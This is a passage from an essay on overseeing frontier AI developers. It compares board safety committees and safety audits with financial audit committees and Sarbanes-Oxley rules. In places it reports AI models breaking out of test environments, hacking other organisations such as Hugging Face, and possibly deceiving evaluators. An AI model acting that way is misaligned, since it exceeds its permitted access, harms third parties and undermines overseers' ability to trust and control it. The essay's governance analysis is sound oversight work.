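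In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004) used the same method on 88 corrections from the 1990s and did find fewer corrections where the committee was independent. They also found fewer where it met at least four times a year and where it had a financial expert.

The two matched studies agree about expertise but not about independence. Investors seem to have valued expertise too. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) examined 702 audit committee appointments made before the Act took effect. Share prices tended to rise when the new member had accounting experience, but not when the member's financial expertise came from elsewhere, such as serving as a chief executive.

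None of this evidence is close to experimental. Honest managers may recruit better directors, and a good committee may uncover more errors, which would make it look worse in a count of corrections. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) reviewed the studies available when Congress acted and concluded that they gave little support for requiring fully independent committees.

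Companies also choose among the people who pass the independence tests. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy found in *Hiring Cheerleaders* (2012) that when companies appointed former stock analysts as independent directors, they tended to pick ones who had rated the company unusually favourably. An AI developer could likewise choose a safety expert who has no financial tie to the company but has a long record of agreeing with it.

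Even a well-chosen director works mostly from papers that executives prepare. Audit committees have a partial remedy, because the auditor examines the company's records and reports to them. OpenAI's board had nothing similar for safety in 2022. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker notes that an outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. But directors need to be able to rely on what the chief executive tells them in order to oversee safety.

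### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to object to the change.

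The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Unlike nearly every other checker at a frontier developer, it isn't limited to rules that management wrote.

The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. With an approval right, the company would normally need the committee's agreement before a launch, whereas with a power to halt, the company can launch unless the committee intervenes. How the two powers would work together depends on the wording of the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

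On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, and it can't end the agreement alone. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute. This gives the committee some of the outside backing that an audit committee gets from the stock exchanges.

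The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said requests for more data had caused other delays, and he recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the delays happened.

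Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board. He can attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees, and he receives the information that board regularly gets. But these rights don't give him access to information that management leaves out of the directors' papers.

Most of the nonprofit's other directors also sit on the commercial board, so they oversee decisions they may have helped to make. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reported that within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the commercial board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

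Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, still thinks little has changed since 2023. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that Altman selected the current board and that its directors are hardly more constrained than the old ones, though he doubts they will do anything drastic soon. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the terms were stronger than earlier proposals, but that directors on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

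The memorandum addresses this through annual training for these directors on their duties to each board. The commercial company's chief compliance officer helps provide the training, which may make it less independent, since the company is helping to teach the people who oversee it.

Rule 10A-3 would not solve the problem either. It covers payments from a company to a director, but not payments from the director's business to the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both boards, run companies that buy OpenAI's services.

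The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit is entitled to such staff, because the company must provide the people, models and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why it would help the committee to have its own staff. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the hacking test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. The committee is overseeing the investigation, but nobody outside the company knows whether it had heard about the earlier warning signs. Executives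 could not have told the committee about anything they had not noticed themselves. An engineer working for the committee, with access to incident logs, might have asked about the June activity before the attack.

### Anthropic's trust and its board

Anthropic relies on choosing the right directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill four of the seven seats, and the founders fill the other three through a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, which is a stricter test than Rule 10A-3 applies to directors.

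Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

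The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but did not have a majority in early October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the arrangement. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could have gained a majority by filling the seat.

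The trustees elect their own successors, and four of the five seats were filled at the time of the October filing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth became vacant when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee, but a waiting period before trustees could join the company would keep the question from arising.

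According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus rules out any authority for the trust over daily management or strategy. The trustees advise executives and receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but their real power comes from choosing directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

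Safety oversight therefore falls mainly to the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of its safety and risk committee in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. Narasimhan knows how a company tests a dangerous product before selling it, which is useful, but neither man has a background in testing AI models. By contrast, OpenAI's committee has a chair who can read the technical evidence, but most of its members also sit on the commercial board.

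The safety committee's authority is less clear than its membership. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, requires a written charter for the audit committee and specifies some of its contents. It doesn't require one for a safety committee, so Anthropic's board can decide what powers that committee has and later change them.

Anthropic's directors also have a different duty from OpenAI's. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors therefore have to weigh lost revenue when deciding whether to delay a dangerous model, whereas OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider it.

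### Where the listing rules stop

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and now has to meet Rule 10A-3, which requires a newly listed company to have one independent member on its audit committee at first, a majority after 90 days and a fully independent committee after a year. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some other rules, but not from the audit committee requirement. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on the committee that nominates directors.

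The audit committee's legal duties cover the accounts. It oversees the firm that audits the financial statements, settles disagreements about financial reporting and receives complaints about accounting. A dangerous AI model would fall under these duties only indirectly, for instance if it might cause a loss large enough to disclose to investors. The New York Stock Exchange also requires audit committees to discuss how the company assesses and manages risk in general. Nasdaq, where Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Anthropic are listed, has no matching rule.

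Companies can voluntarily expand the audit committee's duties. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders voted down a proposal from the investment firm Trillium to add AI to its audit committee's duties. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of the votes, so other shareholders could not have passed the proposal without them. Meta has an audit and risk committee and a privacy committee, the latter required by its settlement with the FTC, but neither the audit committee requirement nor the settlement requires its directors to review dangerous model capabilities.

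The White House Accord, which Google, Meta and SpaceX (xAI's parent) signed, calls for an independent board committee on safety controls. A company could give this job to its existing audit committee. That would be quick, and the members would already be independent, but the company chose them for their knowledge of accounting.

OpenAI will have two committees that could receive an auditor's report of a broken safety control, and someone will have to decide which one does. Its commercial board must have an audit and risk committee made up of independent directors, and its nonprofit has the Safety and Security Committee.

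### The powers a safety committee would need

An audit committee has no general power to stop its company from selling a product, and it rarely needs one. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, so an auditor that refuses to sign can cause the company serious trouble with the exchange, lenders and investors. American law does not require anyone's signature before a developer releases a model. A safety committee therefore needs the power to block a release, along with versions of most of the powers that audit committees have.

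| Audit committee | Equivalent for model safety | OpenAI's position under the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Members take no outside fees from the company | No outside fees and no shares | Chair is off the commercial board; most other nonprofit directors are on both |
| Hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Hires, pays and oversees outside evaluators and safety auditors | No such power |
| Hires advisers on a budget it sets | Its own engineers, model access and computing power | Nonprofit's board settles disputes over the resources it needs |
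| Company discloses whether it has a financial expert | Company discloses whether it has an expert in testing models | No such duty |
| No power to stop a product | Launches wait for its approval | Power to halt releases and an approval right |

Every regular committee meeting should also include a private session with the head of capability testing and the outside evaluator. A tester who thinks her team got a weakened version of the model could then say so without asking for a special meeting. An evaluator that the committee hired would also have less reason to keep quiet than Andersen had.

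A ban on owning shares goes further than Rule 10A-3, which lets a director own a large stake because shareholders also lose money when the accounts are false. But shareholders would not bear most of the harm if a model helped someone release a virus. Anthropic's expected valuation before its listing was $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a director with 0.01% of the company would have held $150 million in shares, and a delayed launch could have cost that director far more than a year's board pay.

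Such a ban would make experts harder to find, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer and been paid partly in its shares. A company could ask them to sell their shares before joining, or let them serve as paid advisers to the committee without a vote. Given the accounting evidence, it would be a mistake to respond by appointing directors who are independent but can't follow the test results.

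## Internal and external audit of safety controls

A committee of part-time directors can read a test report, but it can't find out for itself whether staff follow the company's security rules day to day. Auditors check this, working either in the company's internal audit function or for an outside firm whose reports investors, customers and regulators may also rely on.

### An audit of access to model weights

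A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a careful developer limits who can read them. To check whether those limits work, its internal auditors could follow the steps that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts from the profession's standards.

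The head of internal audit first lists what could go badly wrong. She scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and harm, then multiplies the two scores. Theft of the weights by a foreign government gets 3 × 5 = 15, and misuse of an unreleased model by staff gets 2 × 4 = 8. Next she traces how a thief could reach the weights and notes each control meant to prevent or detect the theft, such as approval of new accounts, closure of old ones, and alarms on large downloads. Her staff can't test everything in a year, so she proposes a plan that puts the highest risks first. The board's audit committee approves the plan, which sets aside 80 working days to audit access to the weights. Managers can comment on the plan, but they can't remove that audit.

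The auditors then ask whether the controls would work if everyone followed them, and whether everyone does. They take a random sample of 60 accounts opened during the year and ask to see the approval for each. If staff had skipped 5% of approvals, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one skipped approval. They don't need a sample for old accounts, because they can check the personnel records against all 240 accounts that can read the weights. They take the list of accounts directly from the access system, since a list prepared by the security team might leave out accounts the team had forgotten.

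All 60 approvals are in order, but the comparison turns up a problem. The auditors write it up in four parts:

- Criterion: under the company's security standard, people lose access within 24 hours of leaving the model's team.
- Condition: nine of the 240 accounts belong to people who have moved to other teams, one of them 71 days ago.
- Cause: the personnel system alerts the security team when someone leaves the company, but not when someone changes teams.
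- Effect: an attacker has nine extra accounts to steal, and their owners are unlikely to notice if someone else uses them.

Closing the nine accounts takes a few minutes, but it doesn't fix the cause, and the problem will soon recur unless the personnel system changes. The auditors rate the finding "high" and send it to the head of security, who closes the accounts and promises to connect the two systems by the end of March. The audit committee receives the finding and the promise together.

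In April the auditors check the accounts of everyone who has changed teams since the repair. Those accounts are closed. But two contractors who finished in February still have access, because contractors don't appear in the personnel system, so the auditors keep the finding open.

If the security team had refused to hand over the account list, the auditors could have offered only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the usual "reasonable assurance". Gomez and colleagues say auditors in this position should explain how the missing evidence affects what they can conclude.

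### Reporting bad news to directors

The "high" rating is a judgement. One might expect auditors to judge more frankly when they report to independent directors than to the managers responsible for the problem. Norman, Rose and Rose tested this in *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk* (2010), an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The auditors rated a company's fraud risk, some on the understanding that they reported to its audit committee and others that they reported to management.

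Auditors who reported to the audit committee gave lower risk ratings. They also saw more personal danger in reporting a high risk to the committee than to management. This is understandable, because warning directors can embarrass executives who still influence an auditor's career.

The experiment used a written case about fraud, so real auditors of AI safety controls might behave differently, and a lower rating isn't necessarily wrong. Still, the result suggests that a reporting line to the board may not be enough to make auditors candid. A developer could reduce the pressure by defining the ratings in advance, for instance by counting any unauthorised account with access to weights as "high". The auditor would then have less room to soften the rating, and executives would have less reason to blame her for it.

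### Schuett's case and its limits

Schuett argues that internal auditors could help frontier developers most by finding risk practices that don't work. He gives four reasons why a model's tests might mislead its developer. Staff may never test for some capabilities. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who build a model often test it too, and may play down worrying results because they want to release it. And most tests record what a model does without explaining why, which would be a serious weakness if the model could behave deceptively.

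Auditors could ask how a developer's staff choose their tests, and could compare those tests with the ones other developers use. They could try to predict later results from earlier ones, to see how far the tests generalise. They could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. With enough technical skill, they could also test whether a model deceives its evaluators.

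He would also have auditors check whether the company follows its own safety framework, since staff who want to avoid a costly pause may comply only superficially. Auditors could look for superficial compliance by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

Internal audit would also benefit the board, because its head would tell directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. Schuett adds that employees could bring concerns to internal audit, though he concedes that this isn't a typical part of its job.

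The first limitation Schuett discusses is that internal audit can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, and that fixing them and repeating the assessment could have taken weeks or months more. He replies that hasty launches are expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But that example is weak support for his argument, because Bard's mistakes were factual, and an auditor checking safety controls might well have passed it.

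Managers can also capture internal auditors, because they often find informal ways to influence them even when the auditors formally report to the board. Schuett therefore wants external auditors and independent testers to complement internal audit. This only works if the outsiders are harder to influence, and a developer that chooses and pays its own outside reviewers may influence them in much the same way.

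Finally, the benefits depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both AI and auditing. A developer can teach auditors about AI or teach AI governance specialists to audit, and Schuett recommends a mix of the two.

A 2024 review of public information found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function for safety risks. The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have internal auditors. Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Meta trade, does not; it proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Large technology companies have internal auditors anyway, but those auditors mostly have other priorities.

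Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team has done something close to one part of internal audit since 2024. It has an explicit mandate to show how the company's methods for controlling models could fail, and it reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. But the team does research on models, and it has no public, board-approved plan for auditing the company's other controls. The internal teams that companies promised in the White House Accord may come closer to internal audit if they report to directors and take no part in the work they check.

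### Scope, staffing, timing and access

Gomez and colleagues separate audits into three levels, which differ in cost and in how long the results stay useful:

| Level | Example | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | What the auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the filters block dangerous requests from determined attackers? | Quickly, as attackers find new methods | High | Theft of the weights |
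| System | Do old accounts lose access to the weights? | More slowly | Medium | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Low | Controls that exist only on paper |

AI developers have concentrated on the first level, largely by hiring outsiders to test models. Recent incidents suggest that they have neglected the second level. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. An auditor could have checked how well those test environments were isolated without knowing much about the models inside them.

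Gomez and colleagues warn developers against relying on governance audits alone, which may be tempting because they are the cheapest and least disruptive kind. Their example is Equifax, a credit bureau that lost the personal data of well over 100 million people in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but it had not patched a known flaw in its software.

A developer can staff these audits with employees, an outside firm, or a mixture. Employees know the systems and already work within the company's security arrangements, but outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the systems and needs access to secrets. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British online bank, used an outside firm for internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.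 For AI developers, Gomez and colleagues favour a head of internal audit on staff who brings in specialists as needed. This seems right, since someone has to keep track of what the head of security promises and check months later whether it was done.

How often to audit is harder to settle. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. An urgent review takes six to eight weeks, so a new model could be halfway to being replaced when the results arrive. But more frequent audits take time from the engineers who build the safeguards.

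Automation helps with some controls. In the weights example, a program could compare the accounts with the personnel records every night, and it would have flagged each of the nine stray accounts the morning after a transfer. Someone would still have to audit the program, which would have missed the two contractors for the same reason the staff did.

Auditors also need sensitive information, and a careless auditor could leak it. Gomez and colleagues propose tiers of access. General auditors would read policies and personnel records on ordinary company systems. Technical auditors who need to see weights or the results of attacks on a model would work in a "clean room" that has no internet connection, prevents them from copying files and logs everything they do. A developer can also limit the number of queries an auditor makes and the period of access, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it let Apollo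 Research, which tests models for deception, study the hidden reasoning of two models.

Many audits need much less than this. The auditors in the weights example never saw the weights, only a list of who could.

### How American law controls financial auditors

Listed companies pay their own outside auditors, which tempts the auditors to please them. After Enron's collapse, Congress addressed this conflict of interest in several ways in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

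Under Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers must report each year on whether the company's controls over its accounts work. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor of larger companies to test those controls and publish its own opinion. For example, a company that sells equipment with a right of return might have a clerk check every large contract before the sales department counts the revenue. The auditor examines a sample of contracts for evidence that the clerk checked them. If a failure creates a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts, it is a "material weakness", and the auditor must conclude that the controls are not effective.

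A financial auditor who finds a serious weakness in a company's controls has to conclude that they are ineffective, even if the financial statements turn out to be correct. AI developers could usefully adopt this rule, because auditors could then find weak safeguards before a catastrophe occurs. An external auditor could, for example, fail a developer for leaving nine stray user accounts open, even if nobody had stolen anything.

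The Act also bars an audit firm from keeping its client's books, designing its financial systems or running its internal audit. Arthur Andersen had taken over much of Enron's internal audit while it audited Enron's accounts, which left it reviewing its own work. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a senior finance job at the client without first waiting a year, the firm generally can't continue as auditor.

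Auditors also need oversight. Accounting firms used to review one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around the time Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC supervises and that listed companies and brokers pay for through a compulsory fee. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read the working papers. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors often choose risky ones.

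Auditors have also tried to game the inspections. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges, in part because some senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and then revised the paperwork for those audits.

### What these rules cost and achieve

The evidence in favour of inspection is fairly good. Some governments refused to let American inspectors visit auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that were open to inspection with those that were not. Auditors open to inspection reported more material weaknesses and warned more often that a client might go out of business, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the comparison is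 more convincing than a simple before-and-after study.

Inspection may also drive out weak auditors. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they tended to be of lower quality than those that stayed.

Researchers disagree more about Section 404(b). Companies below a certain size were exempt from some of its requirements, so researchers can compare companies just above and below the threshold. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) found that compliance made small companies report their profits more cautiously but reduced their market value overall. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) is more favourable to the requirements. It estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit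 fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in operating performance because they failed to fix problems with their controls.

Both studies concern small companies, for which an audit is a large expense. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000 in the year a company lost its exemption. Even a safety audit that cost a hundred times as much would be a minor expense for Google or Anthropic, whose concern would be the delay rather than the fee.

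### Outside reviews of AI developers

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. In the weights example, a compliance reviewer would ask whether people lost access within 24 hours, while an adequacy reviewer would ask whether a spy could still do the damage within that time. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 had committed to compliance reviews.

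METR's reviews for AI developers show how much an external reviewer's access can vary. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, relying mainly on interviews and written answers, including Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions. It did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself, but it said where it found the evidence strong and where it found it limited. It also reviewed how OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to do dangerous things. METR relied on documents about the method and ran no tests of its own. In October 2026 it published a review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, for which the company had given outside researchers unusually deep access.

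These reviews are valuable, but each covers one report, one set of tests or one control, on terms the developer agreed to. METR calls itself a research organisation and doesn't consider itself an auditor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more ambitious plan, in which auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, auditors look mainly at a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them, which is about the best that current reviews achieve. At the second, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits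 at the top two levels. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, soon, for the leading developers.

The paper also proposes rules for auditors. They would disclose their financial ties to developers and work on standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor, or the reverse. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test AI models or sell certification, which would gain from more auditing. Others work at universities and research institutes, which would gain less directly or not at all.

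### The accord's undefined auditor

The White House Accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both meet this commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it then examines. The other might limit the audit to minor risks and let customers mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

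Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, so stricter qualifications could bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) similarly calls for rules, adding that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless rivals who undercut them. The article states this commercial interest openly, and also fairly describes how a market for audits can go wrong, since a client that wants a clean report has little reason to pay extra for a thorough search.

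People outside the industry have made related objections. Writing for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

| Question | Financial auditor of a large US-listed company | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the audit? | A firm registered with the PCAOB | An accredited auditor, with endorsements for specialties | Not defined |
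| Can it have other ties to the client? | The law bans many services | It must disclose financial ties | Not defined |
| Who checks its work? | The PCAOB | A similar nonprofit | Nobody |
| How long does the result last? | Until the next annual audit | Until a key assumption stops being true | Not defined |

The signatories could fill these gaps themselves. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could start by barring auditors from reviewing controls they helped design. But the signatories would be writing the rules for their own auditors. Under the deadlines Stan reported, each is also due to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, so any later standards will have to fit auditors already under contract.

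### Speed, secrecy and scarce expertise

The speed at which models are replaced is a serious problem for auditing them. An eight-week review of GPT-6 Astra that began on the day of its launch would have ended in late October, shortly before OpenAI published the safety report for the model's successor. But the rules for approving a release or closing an account don't change with every model, so auditors can examine those once a year and leave the models to continuous testing. Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit list the assumptions behind its conclusions, so that a finding lapses automatically when, say, the company replaces the filter that the auditor tested.

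Secrecy is less of an obstacle to auditing inside the company than it might seem. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Each additional person with access to a model is someone a spy could recruit, but clean rooms and expiring access reduce that risk.

Investors see only a financial auditor's short opinion, not the working papers, but they have some reason to trust it because PCAOB inspectors may read those papers later. If an AI auditor publishes a heavily edited summary and no inspector can review the evidence behind it, the public has to take the auditor's word instead of the developer's.

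Schuett, Desai, and Gomez and colleagues all worry that too few people have the expertise to audit safety controls, and money won't fix the shortage quickly. Many of the people who can judge a dangerous-capability test have ties to a developer, so a long waiting period before they could work as auditors would make auditors more independent but leave fewer of them available. Desai suggests combining people who understand models with people who know how to test controls and weigh evidence, since neither group can do the whole job.

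The shortage affects some audits more than others. An ordinary security auditor could have found the nine stray accounts, but probably couldn't tell whether testers had drawn out a model's full ability in biology. A developer that has to hire someone by the end of December could start with a security audit, provided the auditor states in the report that nobody has yet audited the capability testing.

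## What an audit can show when the company wrote the standard

The auditor reported nine stray accounts because they broke the company's own rule that people lose access within 24 hours. The longest delay was 71 days, so she would have had nothing to report if management had allowed 90 days, even though a thief could still have used the accounts.

An auditor could confirm that the company followed its rule without asking whether the rule was adequate. To judge adequacy, she would have to compare the rule with the danger, using some basis besides the company's own opinion. Financial auditors seldom have to do this, because other bodies have already decided how companies must count their revenue. An auditor of a frontier developer faces the problem almost as soon as she starts reading the safety framework. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was giving assurance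 even on whether developers followed their frameworks.

### Criteria an auditor can use

Auditors call the standard they measure against the criteria. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, which covers accountants' reports on matters other than financial statements, an accountant may take a job only if she has reason to believe that the criteria are suitable and that readers can see them. Suitable criteria have four attributes, which the rule about closing accounts can illustrate:

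- Objectivity: the criteria are free from bias. A rule that counted only the old accounts the security team had noticed would favour the team.
- Measurability: different people can measure against them with reasonably consistent results. Two auditors will agree on "within 24 hours" but perhaps not on "promptly".
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that would change the conclusion. A rule for employees alone would miss the two contractors who kept their access.
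- Relevance: they bear on the matter in question. The number of staff who took a security course tells an auditor little about who can still log in.

A company may write its own criteria. The accountant can ordinarily treat criteria as suitable if a group of experts wrote them and published a draft for comment. If her client or its industry association wrote them without such a process, she has to check them against the four attributes herself.

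The client also chooses among suitable criteria. The PCAOB's example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by resolved complaints and another by repeat purchases within three months. An auditor can honestly confirm either figure, so a company with many resolved complaints and few returning customers can choose to report resolved complaints.

An accountant should refuse the job if the criteria are so vague that competent people could not ordinarily reach similar results. She can't do a lighter check and offer weaker assurance instead, because the standard stays vague however much evidence she gathers. Under the international rules, IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, she raises the problem with the client and, if the client won't fix it, declines the work unless a law requires her to do it. If she discovers the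 problem after starting, she has to consider withdrawing. If she stays, she can't give a clean report and must qualify her conclusion, reach an adverse one, or state that she can't reach one.

These rules bind accountants who work under them, but the White House Accord does not require its auditors to follow them. A security firm or a research organisation could accept vague criteria without breaking any professional rule. A developer's board could fix this by putting the four attributes into the auditor's contract.

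Accountants have worked with an industry's self-written rules before. In 1986, after scandals over the prices they charged the Pentagon, American defence contractors signed a set of ethics principles and agreed to answer an annual questionnaire about their policies. A contractor could hire its accountant to check the answers. The PCAOB's *AT Section 9101* explains how to do this check and requires the accountant to disclaim any opinion on whether the ethics programme worked or whether staff obeyed procurement law.

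Even a check this limited can catch an inadequate answer. In one of the model reports, a contractor claims to tell employees what became of their complaints by circulating newspaper articles and press releases about violations it has reported to the government. The accountant rejects this answer because employees would learn nothing about complaints that never went to the government. She could do so partly because the contractors shared one questionnaire, whereas each AI developer has written its own framework.

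### Where finance gets its standards

When a finance chief wants to count $100 million of revenue and the auditor thinks $30 million should wait, they argue about an accounting standard that neither of them wrote. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the American standards. It is a private body with seven full-time members, who must leave their previous employers. It publishes drafts, takes comments and votes, and the SEC recognises the resulting standards as authoritative. The company can lobby FASB, but it can't change the revenue rule before the end of the quarter.

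Companies sometimes succeed in lobbying an outside standard-setter. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count the stock options they gave employees as an expense. Companies objected, the Senate passed a resolution against the idea by 88 votes to 9, and FASB settled for disclosure in a footnote. It did not require companies to count the expense until 2004, after Enron and WorldCom had changed the politics. Pressure from companies can therefore cause an outside standard-setter to get a rule wrong for a decade, but in this case the pressure was public and all companies had to follow the same rule.

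Controls over the accounts are harder to standardise, because a software company and a supermarket need different ones. Each company designs its own, and the SEC regulates how management evaluates them. Rule 13a-15(c) (eCFR, *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*) requires management to evaluate them against a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that followed due process and distributed the framework widely for public comment.

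The SEC added this requirement after asking whether it should set criteria for management's reports. Everyone who answered wanted criteria, so that investors could compare companies' reports. In its final decision (Federal Register, 2003), the SEC adopted the same four attributes that accountants use. It confirmed that a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) qualified, as did Canadian and British guidance, but it did not prescribe a framework.

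Five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsor COSO. Its internal control framework is the most widely used of its kind, according to Journal of Accountancy's *COSO releases internal control guidance for sustainability reporting* (2023). When COSO revised the framework, it accepted comments on the draft from 19 December 2011 to 31 March 2012. It received 96 letters containing over 1,000 comments, and more than 100 responses to an online survey.

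COSO's framework is itself vague. One of its 17 principles is that a company shows commitment to integrity and ethical values, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company does. Auditors can still use the framework because a weak control over the accounts matters only if it could let a material error through, and FASB's rules define what counts as an error. An AI developer that adopted a framework like COSO's would have no agreed definition of the failure its controls should prevent.

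### A score of 62%

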